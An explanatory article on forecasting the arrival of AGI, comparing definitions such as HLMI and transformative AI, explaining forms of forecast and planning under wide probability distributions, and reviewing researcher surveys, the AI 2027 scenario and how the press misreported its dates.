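# Forecasting AGI: arrival dates compared with rates of capability growth and deployment

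## What an AGI forecast predicts, and the forms it takes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. An AGI forecast estimates when such AI will exist, or how fast AI is approaching that level. Governments, companies and individuals use these forecasts to decide how soon to prepare for machines that could do a large share of human work. The forecasts come from surveys of researchers, prediction platforms, trend lines fitted to test results, models of computing power, company executives and scenario writers. Some forecasts put AGI in the next century, while a few people say it already exists. The dates vary partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving. Much of the rest of the variation arises because they use "AGI" to refer to different events.

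METR's *AGI*, a briefing by a research group that evaluates AI systems, traces an early definition of the term to 1997, when Mark Gubrud, writing about international security, described systems that could replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) recounts how the meaning has changed since then. Many people now use "AGI" to mean superhuman intelligence, although how general a system is and how capable it is are separate questions. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else, and the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, concludes that AGI arrived with those early models. Joscha Bach, who helped to found the field, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to read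 the whole internet first.

### The main targets

The best-known company definition of AGI, from OpenAI's 2018 charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues point out that this leaves open which tasks count and how much "most" is. So a system that did all office work but no plumbing might or might not qualify.

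Surveys of AI researchers need tighter wording, and the most cited ones, run by the group AI Impacts, use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to set aside tasks where being human is the advantage, such as jury service, to think of "feasibility, not adoption", and to assume that scientific work continues without major disruption. Requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply sets a very high bar, but asking about feasibility lowers it because the machines don't have to be in use.

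The same surveys also ask about full automation of labor, which arrives when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Researchers placed it about 70 years later than HLMI, although the two targets seem similar, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large. They note that only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted, that respondents had considered particular jobs just before answering about full automation, and that some may have answered about adoption despite being told not to.

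Secondary sources easily confuse these definitions, as the RAND review does. Its summary defines HLMI as machines that outperform people at every task. Its chapter on definitions uses a much lower bar from an older survey, systems that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, and a later chapter attaches the numbers of Grace and colleagues to that older definition. The summary also says full automation of labor requires economic deployment, although the survey question expressly ruled out that requirement. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) uses a third definition. Its 2019 survey defined HLMI as machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Anyone who sees a date for "HLMI" needs to know which definition it uses.

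LEAP, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses another definition. Its AGI must beat the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, in Korean). This is stricter than HLMI on quality, because it compares AI with top experts instead of ordinary workers, but it is looser on cost and leaves out physical tasks.

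Other definitions measure cognitive abilities rather than job performance. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It adapts human test batteries to measure ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the standard framework for modern intelligence tests: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both models scored zero on storing long-term memories. Newer models have since replaced both, so these scores don't show how far current models are from AGI.

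The score's weak point is that it weights all abilities equally. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage earns 9 points for speed, though one may doubt that a system unable to retain new information is generally intelligent. By the same arithmetic, a system with no lasting memory but perfect marks on everything else would score 90. Hendrycks and colleagues state that the score does not directly predict automation or diffusion, meaning the spread of a technology through firms, jobs and households.

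Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines two levels of AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. "Minimal AGI" is an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies, and Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. The same view of AI progress therefore gives him two AGI dates. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" in a sense closer to Legg's full AGI. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis's proposed test is whether a system trained only on what was known in 1911 could derive general relativity.

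Finally, transformative AI is defined by its effect on society rather than by comparison with human ability. It means AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, which modellers often translate into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. METR lists other definitions based on results, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output. The date when AI meets any of these definitions depends on customers, laws and investment as well as on what the AI can do.

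| Target | Human yardstick | Breadth | Cost condition | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI charter | "Humans", unspecified | Most economically valuable work | None | Not mentioned |
| HLMI, as Grace and colleagues word it | Human workers | Every task | Cheaper than people | Included |
| Full automation of labor | Human workers | Every occupation | Cheaper than people | Included |
| LEAP panel | Top 10% of experts | 90% of non-physical tasks | Up to five times human cost | Excluded |
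| Psychometric score | Well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | None | Excluded |
| Minimal AGI | Most people | Typical cognitive tasks | None | Excluded |
| Transformative AI | None | Size of the change in society | None | Not mentioned |

### Existing, in use, changing society

Even with the definition fixed, a date can refer to any of three moments, which Sarma and colleagues separate. A capability *exists* when some system first has it, probably inside the company that built it. It is *deployed* when widely used products or workflows include it. *Societal transformation* begins when AI measurably changes productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale. Computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will exist, while economists mostly forecast the transformation.

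A computer scientist who forecasts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who forecasts "no major labor impact until 2045" can both be right. Suppose a laboratory has a system in 2030 that meets its definition of AGI, but the system is expensive to run, regulators keep it out of medicine and law, and the developer restricts access for security reasons. Prices then fall, rules change, and firms slowly reorganise their work around the system, so it has no major effect on employment until 2045.

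But the two forecasts fit together only if the lag is about fifteen years, which is a third forecast that neither forecaster has made. Sarma and colleagues cite the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains trailed adoption by two to four decades. They also warn against relying on that precedent, because software spreads over existing networks and a sufficiently capable AI might help to deploy itself. A long lag is easy to picture with minimal AGI, whose definition has no cost condition. With HLMI, though, machines could do every task more cheaply than people from 2030 onwards, and employers would have to forgo nearly all of that saving for fifteen years. That could happen, but it would be much stranger, and anyone who combines those two dates should explain why adoption would be so slow.

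Differences in definition do not explain every dispute about AGI. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Definitions still matter in practice, however. In RAND's 2024 wargames on AGI, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning time they thought they had.

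### Dates, distributions, rates, conditions and scenarios

The simplest form is the point forecast, which gives a single date, such as "AGI in 2030." It doesn't show whether the forecaster would be surprised if AGI arrived in 2029 or in 2050.

A probability distribution spreads belief over many dates. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2028, a 30% chance in 2029, a 10% chance in each of 2031, 2034, 2038, 2045 and 2060, and a 10% chance of never arriving.

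- The *mode* is the single most likely date. Here it is 2029, with three chips.
- The *median* is the date with even odds of arrival before or after. Five chips lie on 2031 or earlier, so the median is the end of 2031.
- The *80% interval* runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th. One chip has landed by the end of 2028 and nine by the end of 2060, so the interval is 2028 to 2060.

A journalist could truthfully report that this person expects AGI in 2029, in 2031, or some time in the next few decades. An ordinary average can't be calculated, because one chip has no date.

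Few people can state a full probability distribution for when an event will happen, so survey researchers build one from a few answers. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three years, each paired with a probability, fitted a smooth curve to the three points, and averaged the curves across respondents. The averaged curve can show, for example, a 10% chance of the event by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

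A rate forecast describes how fast something measurable is changing and need not mention AGI. The rate is usually stated as a *doubling time*, the time a growing quantity takes to double. For example, an AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the horizon is one hour today and doubles every four months, it will be eight hours in a year, after three doublings, compared with four hours if it doubles every six months.

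Turning a rate into a date takes two more ingredients, a threshold and the assumption that the rate holds:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level)

If the threshold is 160 hours, roughly a month of work, reaching it from one hour takes about 7.3 doublings, or 29 months at the faster rate and 44 months at the slower one. Much of the argument about extrapolated dates is about whether 160 hours has anything to do with AGI, which is a judgement separate from the calculation.

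A conditional forecast holds only if something else happens. The HLMI dates are conditional because respondents assumed that science would continue undisturbed. That condition is easy to omit when quoting the dates, but omitting it can overstate the probability. Someone who gives 50% by 2047 on that assumption, and sees a 20% chance of a disruption that would rule HLMI out by then, has an overall probability of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Forecasts can also be conditional on choices. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to estimate how timelines would move under different investment or diplomatic decisions, because an official can learn little from a bare probability about whether acting would change it.

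A scenario is a connected story of how events could unfold. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It contains many numbers that could later prove wrong, so its predictions can be restated as a rate of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they revised to about 75% in July. They calculated that at the 65% pace, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

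### Two hard cases for "arrival"

All forecasts that name a date for AGI assume that it will arrive and that people will then be able to tell that it has. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four scholars at the University of California San Diego whose fields span philosophy, linguistics and data science, argued in *Nature* that it had already arrived. According to Johnson's report for the university, they argued that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike design or superhuman ability, because no individual person has all of these and people still count as intelligent. They also proposed judging it by rising tiers of evidence rather than a single decisive test. The lowest tier is adequate conversation, the second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving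 in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They considered the first two tiers sufficient and held that language models had reached both.

Hendrycks and colleagues also compare AI with an individual person, but their score implies the opposite answer. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims that AGI exists, explains why: the psychometric standard requires parity across the whole cognitive profile, and the systems tested in 2025 had large gaps in theirs. The *Nature* claim allows for such gaps. An agreement on which gaps disqualify a system, made before anyone looks at the scores, would settle the disagreement, but more benchmark results will not. If a lack of lasting memory disqualifies a system, researchers can test for it by teaching the system something new and checking weeks later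 what it has retained. If no single gap is disqualifying, the *Nature* claim follows from existing results.

The parties would also have to agree on what "the system" is. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same of the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. Within days OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That result might well belong in the top tier of the *Nature* scheme, but a stronger internal model had found the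 proof, and Astra only formalised and checked it. Legg's proposed test is stricter because it requires one system to pass a full suite of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams with complete access to that system must then search for months without finding a weak spot.

The second case comes from Nathan Benaich, an investor who publishes an annual review of the field with forecasts for the coming year. The last of the nine forecasts in the 2026 edition, listed in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), reads in full "AGI 2027." The page gives no definition. The entries near it are far more specific. One is that an agent, with no upgrade to its underlying model, will fail half as often on new tasks after a month of working for customers. In *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) comments on three of the nine forecasts but not this one. That is odd in a series whose forecasts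 are "written to be graded", according to State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*.

Benaich's October 2026 forecast ranges from certain to unlikely, depending on how AGI is defined. By the *Nature* standard, it was already true when it was published. By the psychometric standard, it requires a score of 100. If AGI means HLMI, AI researchers surveyed in late 2023 gave it about a 10% chance by 2027. Using LEAP's definition, Lee reports a median of 2050.

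To make the forecast gradable, Benaich would have to name a definition, a test, a judge and a closing date, and say whether a laboratory's unreleased model counts. Without these details, a forecast can be hard to grade. In 2018 the series forecast that deep learning would continue to dominate the discussion without major alternatives. A year later it graded that forecast "partial", with the note "Yes, but not entirely clear how to evaluate this." Grading can also come too early. One of the 2025 forecasts, about opposition to data centres swaying elections, also got a "partial" because the edition that graded it came out before the November vote. If the next edition also appears in October, "AGI 2027" will be due for grading with more than two months of 2027 left.

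## What a single date says and what it leaves out

"AGI 2027" could be graded if it came with a definition, a test, a judge and a closing date, but it would still be a single year without a probability. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that nobody should plan from such a forecast. He reasons that well-informed people spread their expectations over decades and that good plans depend on this spread. Because a single year omits it, he argues, anyone who plans from the year alone is likely to plan badly.

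### How wide informed forecasts are

Ord's first reason for a wide forecast is that experts disagree. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would possibly exist by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord argues that to hold a narrow range despite this disagreement, you have to believe that equally well-informed people almost never see the matter more clearly than you do, even though among equals that happens about half the time.

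His other reason is that most of these experts are unsure. In 2023 Erdil, the researcher Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, each gave a probability distribution for the year when AI could replace 99% of the jobs then done fully remotely. Their medians were far apart, and differences in definition can't explain much of the gap because they were all answering the same question. But the three distributions overlapped a good deal. In Epoch AI's summary of the leading estimates for transformative AI that year, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

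Some experts have better evidence than others, such as the head of an AI company who sees unreleased models, and they can reasonably be more confident than the crowd. But people who share evidence can still disagree widely. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland belong to the same small group and use the same forecasting model. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives their median dates for AGI as of January 2026: December 2030 for Kokotajlo and January 2035 for Lifland. Lifland's median had been 2060 in 2021 and 2031 in April 2025. A best guess that moves that far in a few years was too uncertain to justify a narrow range.

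People also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, Carlini (2025) describes asking people for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI progress. On one question, a range of 0 to 100 would have been safe, but people gave very narrow ranges. They were overconfident on all the other questions too, and they would probably do no better on a question about AGI.

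New evidence can still narrow a forecast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in August 2026, when three ways of extrapolating gave him nearly the same date for automated coding. That agreement is weaker than it looks, because he had guessed the inputs to all three. The group also now assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a planner still has to consider delays from other causes, such as regulation.

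### What one number drops

Ord's main example is Kokotajlo, because he is well known for expecting AGI soon. The forecast is for AI that can match or beat the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. Its mode is 2028, but Kokotajlo saw only a 27% chance of such AI by then. Its median is 2030, and its 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divides the forecast by US presidential term:

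| Presidential term | Chance of arrival during the term | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| Next, to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| The one after, to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| All later terms | 24% | |

Ord calls the event in this breakdown "transformative AI", although Kokotajlo's forecast is for AI that matches top experts. If transformative AI comes later than that, its chances in the early terms should be lower.

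Ord's own forecast is for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

Kokotajlo's forecast has changed since Ord used it. In April 2026, his median moved about a year and a half earlier, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the August update shortened the group's timelines slightly again. The width of his distribution is also a rough judgement. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), dated 30 December 2025, he gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050, compared with at least 10% in the version Ord quotes.

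No single year sums up a forecast as wide as Kokotajlo's. If he says 2028, he is naming a year by which he thinks AGI probably won't have arrived. If he says 2030, four years after Ord was writing, Ord expects almost everyone to hear "between 3 and 5 years", which leaves out a 10% chance that AGI arrives within one year and a 10% chance that it takes more than 25. Ord imagines a clever policymaker who understands the whole probability distribution and replies that Kokotajlo has no idea when AGI will arrive, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord thinks this undersells the forecast but is still a much better summary than "4 years".

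Quoting single years can also make people seem to disagree when they don't. One person might say that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Ord believes both statements. The first is about an early possibility that would matter enormously, and the second is about which period is more probable.

A median might be enough if everyone's curve had the same shape. Ord observes that the three 2023 forecasts looked like one curve stretched by different amounts, and his figures for Kokotajlo and himself fit that description fairly well. Kokotajlo's 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile are about 1, 4 and 25 years away, and Ord's are 3, 12 and 100. In both forecasts, the 10th percentile is a quarter of the median and the 90th is six to eight times the median. Someone who knew these ratios could reconstruct most of either forecast from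 its median.

But not everyone's forecast has that shape. If Amodei's median in early 2025 was two or three years away, the same rule would leave a 10% chance of waiting at least twelve years, but he said "almost certainly" by 2030. Amodei and Kokotajlo could therefore name the same year and hold very different beliefs about the 2030s. Forecasters can avoid this ambiguity by also giving their 10th and 90th percentiles, which takes only one more line.

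### Two forecasts with the same median

This matters to a planner. Suppose forecasters A and B both have a median AGI arrival date of the end of 2032.

| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2028 | 5% | 20% |
| AGI by 2030 | 20% | 35% |
| AGI by 2032 | 50% | 50% |
| AGI by 2036 | 90% | 65% |
| A project ready in 2028 is in time | 95% | 80% |
| A project ready in 2036 is in time | 10% | 35% |

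A project is "in time" here if it is ready before AGI arrives, and "too late" otherwise. A project ready in 2028 is four times as likely to be too late under B as under A. One ready in 2036 is three and a half times as likely to be in time under B as under A. The forecasts give the same probability only for a project ready in 2032.

This can reverse a decision. Suppose an organisation can afford only one of the two projects, that the slow one would do five times as much good as the quick one, and that either is worthless if AGI comes first. Counting the quick project's benefit as 1, the expected values are:

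- Under A, 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for the quick project and 0.10 × 5 = 0.50 for the slow one.
- Under B, 0.80 × 1 = 0.80 for the quick project and 0.35 × 5 = 1.75 for the slow one.

Both clients were told "2032", but A's client should choose the quick project and B's client should choose the slow one. To be worth choosing, the slow project would have to do 9.5 times as much good as the quick one under A's forecast, but about 2.3 times as much under B's.

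The forecasts also differ in what to expect if 2032 passes without AGI. A put 40 of the remaining 50 percentage points on the following four years, so the chance of AGI by 2036 would then be 80%. B put 15 points on those years, so the chance would be 30%. A's client should then be preparing for AGI to arrive soon, while B's client may still have a long time.

Ord used the same kind of reasoning about whether to write another book. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have real impact, from the first plan to a year or more after publication, and that there is about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within that time. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. On the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord quotes, the book would more likely than not come too late, so it would keep less than half. Judged by a single date, the book would look perfectly safe if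 that date were 2038 and pointless if it were 2030.

A planner might accept all this and still prepare for one early date, because the world will be least ready if AGI comes soon, and much of that preparation will still be useful if it comes late. Ord partly agrees. He wants governments, civil society and academics to give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify, and he grants that work on AI safety and governance may be worth more now, while few people do it. But he suspects that the people already doing this work have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date.

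Such a bet rules out projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field, building an organisation or training students. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first. Plans built for today's world may also fit a later one badly. Ord points out that by 2035 there could be different leading AI companies, double-digit unemployment and a much stronger Chinese chip industry. Preparing for an early date is sensible when the work takes little effort and stays useful. But it is a poor rule for choosing all of one's projects, and even choosing which early date to prepare for requires knowing how likely AGI is to arrive by then. Little of the probability falls before 2028 under A, but a lot does under B.

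### How people misread "2027" and "2034"

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group started its first draft in January 2024, meaning he saw even odds of AGI by 2027. His median moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, says the group kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change". Other members of the team had later medians, and the post suggests treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

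In November 2025, more than seven months after publishing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note near the top explaining that 2027 was the modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. By then many news outlets had reported the scenario as a firm prediction. Ord expects that when 2027 passes without AGI, some people will dismiss the authors, and perhaps everyone who worries about AI risk, as discredited. He writes that academics may hope people hear a named year as a median, but most people treat it as the moment when they can start complaining.

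The "2034" reports came after the group published its new model in December 2025. TechCentral.ie, for example, reported that Kokotajlo and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034. In its January 2026 clarification, the AI Futures Project objected to similar articles in the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other outlets. Those articles had compared the old mode with a different statistic from the new model. They had also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the site used Lifland's settings by default.

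The coding date is an example of the second mistake. The milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Around the time of these reports, Lifland's median forecast for it was early 2032, which fits "the early 2030s", but Kokotajlo's was late 2029.

The statistic was the model's output with every input set to its median, which may differ from the median of the forecast. Suppose AGI requires two independent breakthroughs, each with a 50% chance of happening by 2030. Setting both to their median dates gives 2030 for AGI, but the chance that both have happened by then is only 25%, so the true median is later.

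Comparing each person's median for AGI with that same person's earlier median gives a much smaller delay:

| | April 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 |
| TechCentral.ie's account | Automated coding in 2027 | Automated coding in the early 2030s, superintelligence in 2034 |

The press was right that the forecasts had moved later. But Kokotajlo's median had moved by only about two and a half years, and a reader comparing the "2027" in the title with "2034" would think it had moved by seven. The group accepts some of the blame because it had not published its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings. According to a comment under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, it also wrote to each publication, but only one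 replied, denying any error in its article.

*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) repeated the mistake in October 2026, after it had been corrected, by reporting that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. A few lines later, it gives 2034 as the date for superintelligence. Checking Kokotajlo's December 2025 post for the number alone would not have settled the matter, because 2034 appears there too. It is the year he would expect an Automated Coder if AI's time horizon grew at a steady exponential rate, which was not his main assumption. A reported delay means little unless the reader knows that both dates refer to the same milestone, the same statistic and the same person.

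### The case for naming a date

Kokotajlo and colleagues had good reasons to be specific. They complain that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague", and they wanted people to be able to judge years later who was right. That is difficult with a wide forecast. If someone's 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050, almost no arrival date would show that they were wrong. In the invented example, AGI arriving in 2029 or 2030 wouldn't favor either forecaster, because both gave those two years 15%.

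A date also gives other people something definite to dispute. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, then defines the target precisely enough to test the prediction. On that definition, Redwood puts the chance at about 6%. It wishes Anthropic had been more precise and had also made intermediate predictions. These would help forecasts that give a wide range of dates too, since people could check them long before AGI arrived.

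Officials can also misuse a wide forecast, in two ways that are harder for a minister who has accepted a deadline. Ord fears that many ministers, told that experts find a broad range of dates credible, will choose the one that suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts find that credible too. Others will wait for the uncertainty to clear, but Ord thinks it probably won't until it is too late for anything but hasty, blunt measures.

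Finally, a date lets people plan backwards from it. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI has an internal target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and a company can organise budgets and hiring around a goal like that. A date can be useful even if it isn't the most likely one. The median is usually a poor deadline for people preparing for AGI, because it leaves an even chance of being late. They can instead decide how much risk of being late they will accept and read the deadline off the whole forecast. For a 20% risk, the deadline is the end of 2030 under A and the end of 2028 under B. A three-year project can therefore start as late as the end of 2027 under A, but it had to start by the end of 2025 under B.

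## Asking people: surveys, expert panels and prediction platforms

A planner needs a complete forecast to work out a deadline, but hardly anyone can write down such a forecast unprompted. Survey researchers and forecasting platforms therefore ask many people a few narrow questions and calculate the rest of the forecast from their answers. The most quoted AGI dates come from this work. These dates depend on what the respondents believe, how the researchers asked the questions and how they combined the answers.

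### From three answers to a date

A researcher can fix either the probability or the year and ask respondents for the other. *Forecasting AI Progress* used both formats in its 2019 survey, asking some people "How many years from now will HLMI exist with 10% probability?" and others "How likely is it that HLMI exists in 10 years?" AI Impacts also splits its respondents. Half name the years by which they would give a milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half estimate the chance that it happens within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50.

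Either way, each person supplies three points. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to them, which gives a curve that starts at zero today and levels off towards 100%. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 25% within 20 and 60% within 50. A gamma curve through roughly those points reaches 50% after about 40 years and 90% after a little more than a century, although this person gave no estimate beyond 50 years. Because every gamma curve approaches 100%, it cannot represent the belief that HLMI will never exist.

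Last, Grace and colleagues combined the forecasts by taking the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each year. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 80%, 50% and 5%, the mean is 45%, so the combined curve reaches 50% some time after 2040. Using the median instead would give 2040 exactly. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the survey data, rates the choice between means and medians as having a high impact on the result, but reports very low confidence that medians would be better. Replacing the gamma curve with more flexible ones made little difference.

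The format of the question had a large effect too. In the 2023 survey, respondents who were asked to name years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, while those who were asked to name probabilities put the same chance at 2057. AI Impacts had assigned the formats at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views. The earlier surveys showed the same pattern. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight, which produced the published date of 2047.

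A question's format can affect answers much more when the probabilities are small. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how likely human extinction was by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. No effect this large has been found for AGI dates, but the probabilities forecasters give to the earliest dates are also small, and many planners care most about those dates.

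### The AI Impacts surveys

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. According to its *FAQ* on its methods, 15% took part. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave most questions to a random share of respondents, so 1,714 answered about HLMI and 774 about the full automation of labor. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey, which was much smaller.

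| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The question format can't explain that jump, because even the longer of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years. AI Impacts had also widened the survey from two venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found no notable effect.

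Forecasts for individual tasks moved surprisingly little. Both surveys asked about the same 32 tasks, and the expected dates came forward by only 1.0 years on average. For 11 of the tasks, they moved later. Respondents already expected most of the tasks within ten years, which left less room for movement than for an event decades away. Still, expectations in 2023 had changed far more for the distant goal than for these tasks, which looks more like a general change of mood than the sum of many small revisions.

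AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. The full title of its paper, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, ends "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the expected dates moved earlier again. Those answers are now about two years old, and the 2047 figure, which people still quote as AI researchers' view, is three years old.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

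In all three surveys, forecasts for full automation of labor were more than sixty years later than those for HLMI, though the two seem to describe nearly the same event. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't simply be due to more sceptical people answering about full automation.

Grace and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from differences in the surrounding questions and in how people read the questions. They also suggest that respondents may have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks. The earlier questions about particular jobs may matter even more. Respondents first dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common categories were computing and mathematics (91 answers), science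 (77) and healthcare (56). Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate, which for many respondents was close to their own, will probably give a later date for automating all jobs. The HLMI question did not follow these job questions. AI Impacts could test this explanation by asking both groups the same job questions first.

The 2116 date also depends heavily on the fitted curves. In the questionnaire that AI Impacts (2022) used, respondents in the fixed-years group estimated the chance of full automation within 10, 20 and 50 years. If the 2023 version used the same spans, half the respondents gave no estimate for any year after 2073, and their probabilities for later years came from the fitted curves.

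The answers to the two questions are much closer at the early end. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037, a gap of ten years, compared with 69 years between the medians. For someone deciding how much to prepare for an early arrival, the disagreement is much less serious than the medians suggest.

AI Impacts' reanalysis recommends merging the two sets of answers into one forecast, which would fall between 2047 and 2116, though its author has only moderate confidence in the idea. Merging makes sense if the questions describe the same event and the gap comes from wording. If respondents had different events in mind, the merged date describes neither. In both cases, quoting 2047 alone leaves out that a random sample of the same researchers gave 2116 for something very similar.

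### A panel that forecasts its own opinion

AI Impacts surveys people who have published recently, so a new date may reflect different respondents as well as changed minds. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, questions the same people every month. They include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who are people with top records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave, from April and May 2026. In that wave, 264 panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 for the second time in nine months, on a ten-level scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The same people answered both times, so these small rises reflect changes in their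 views.

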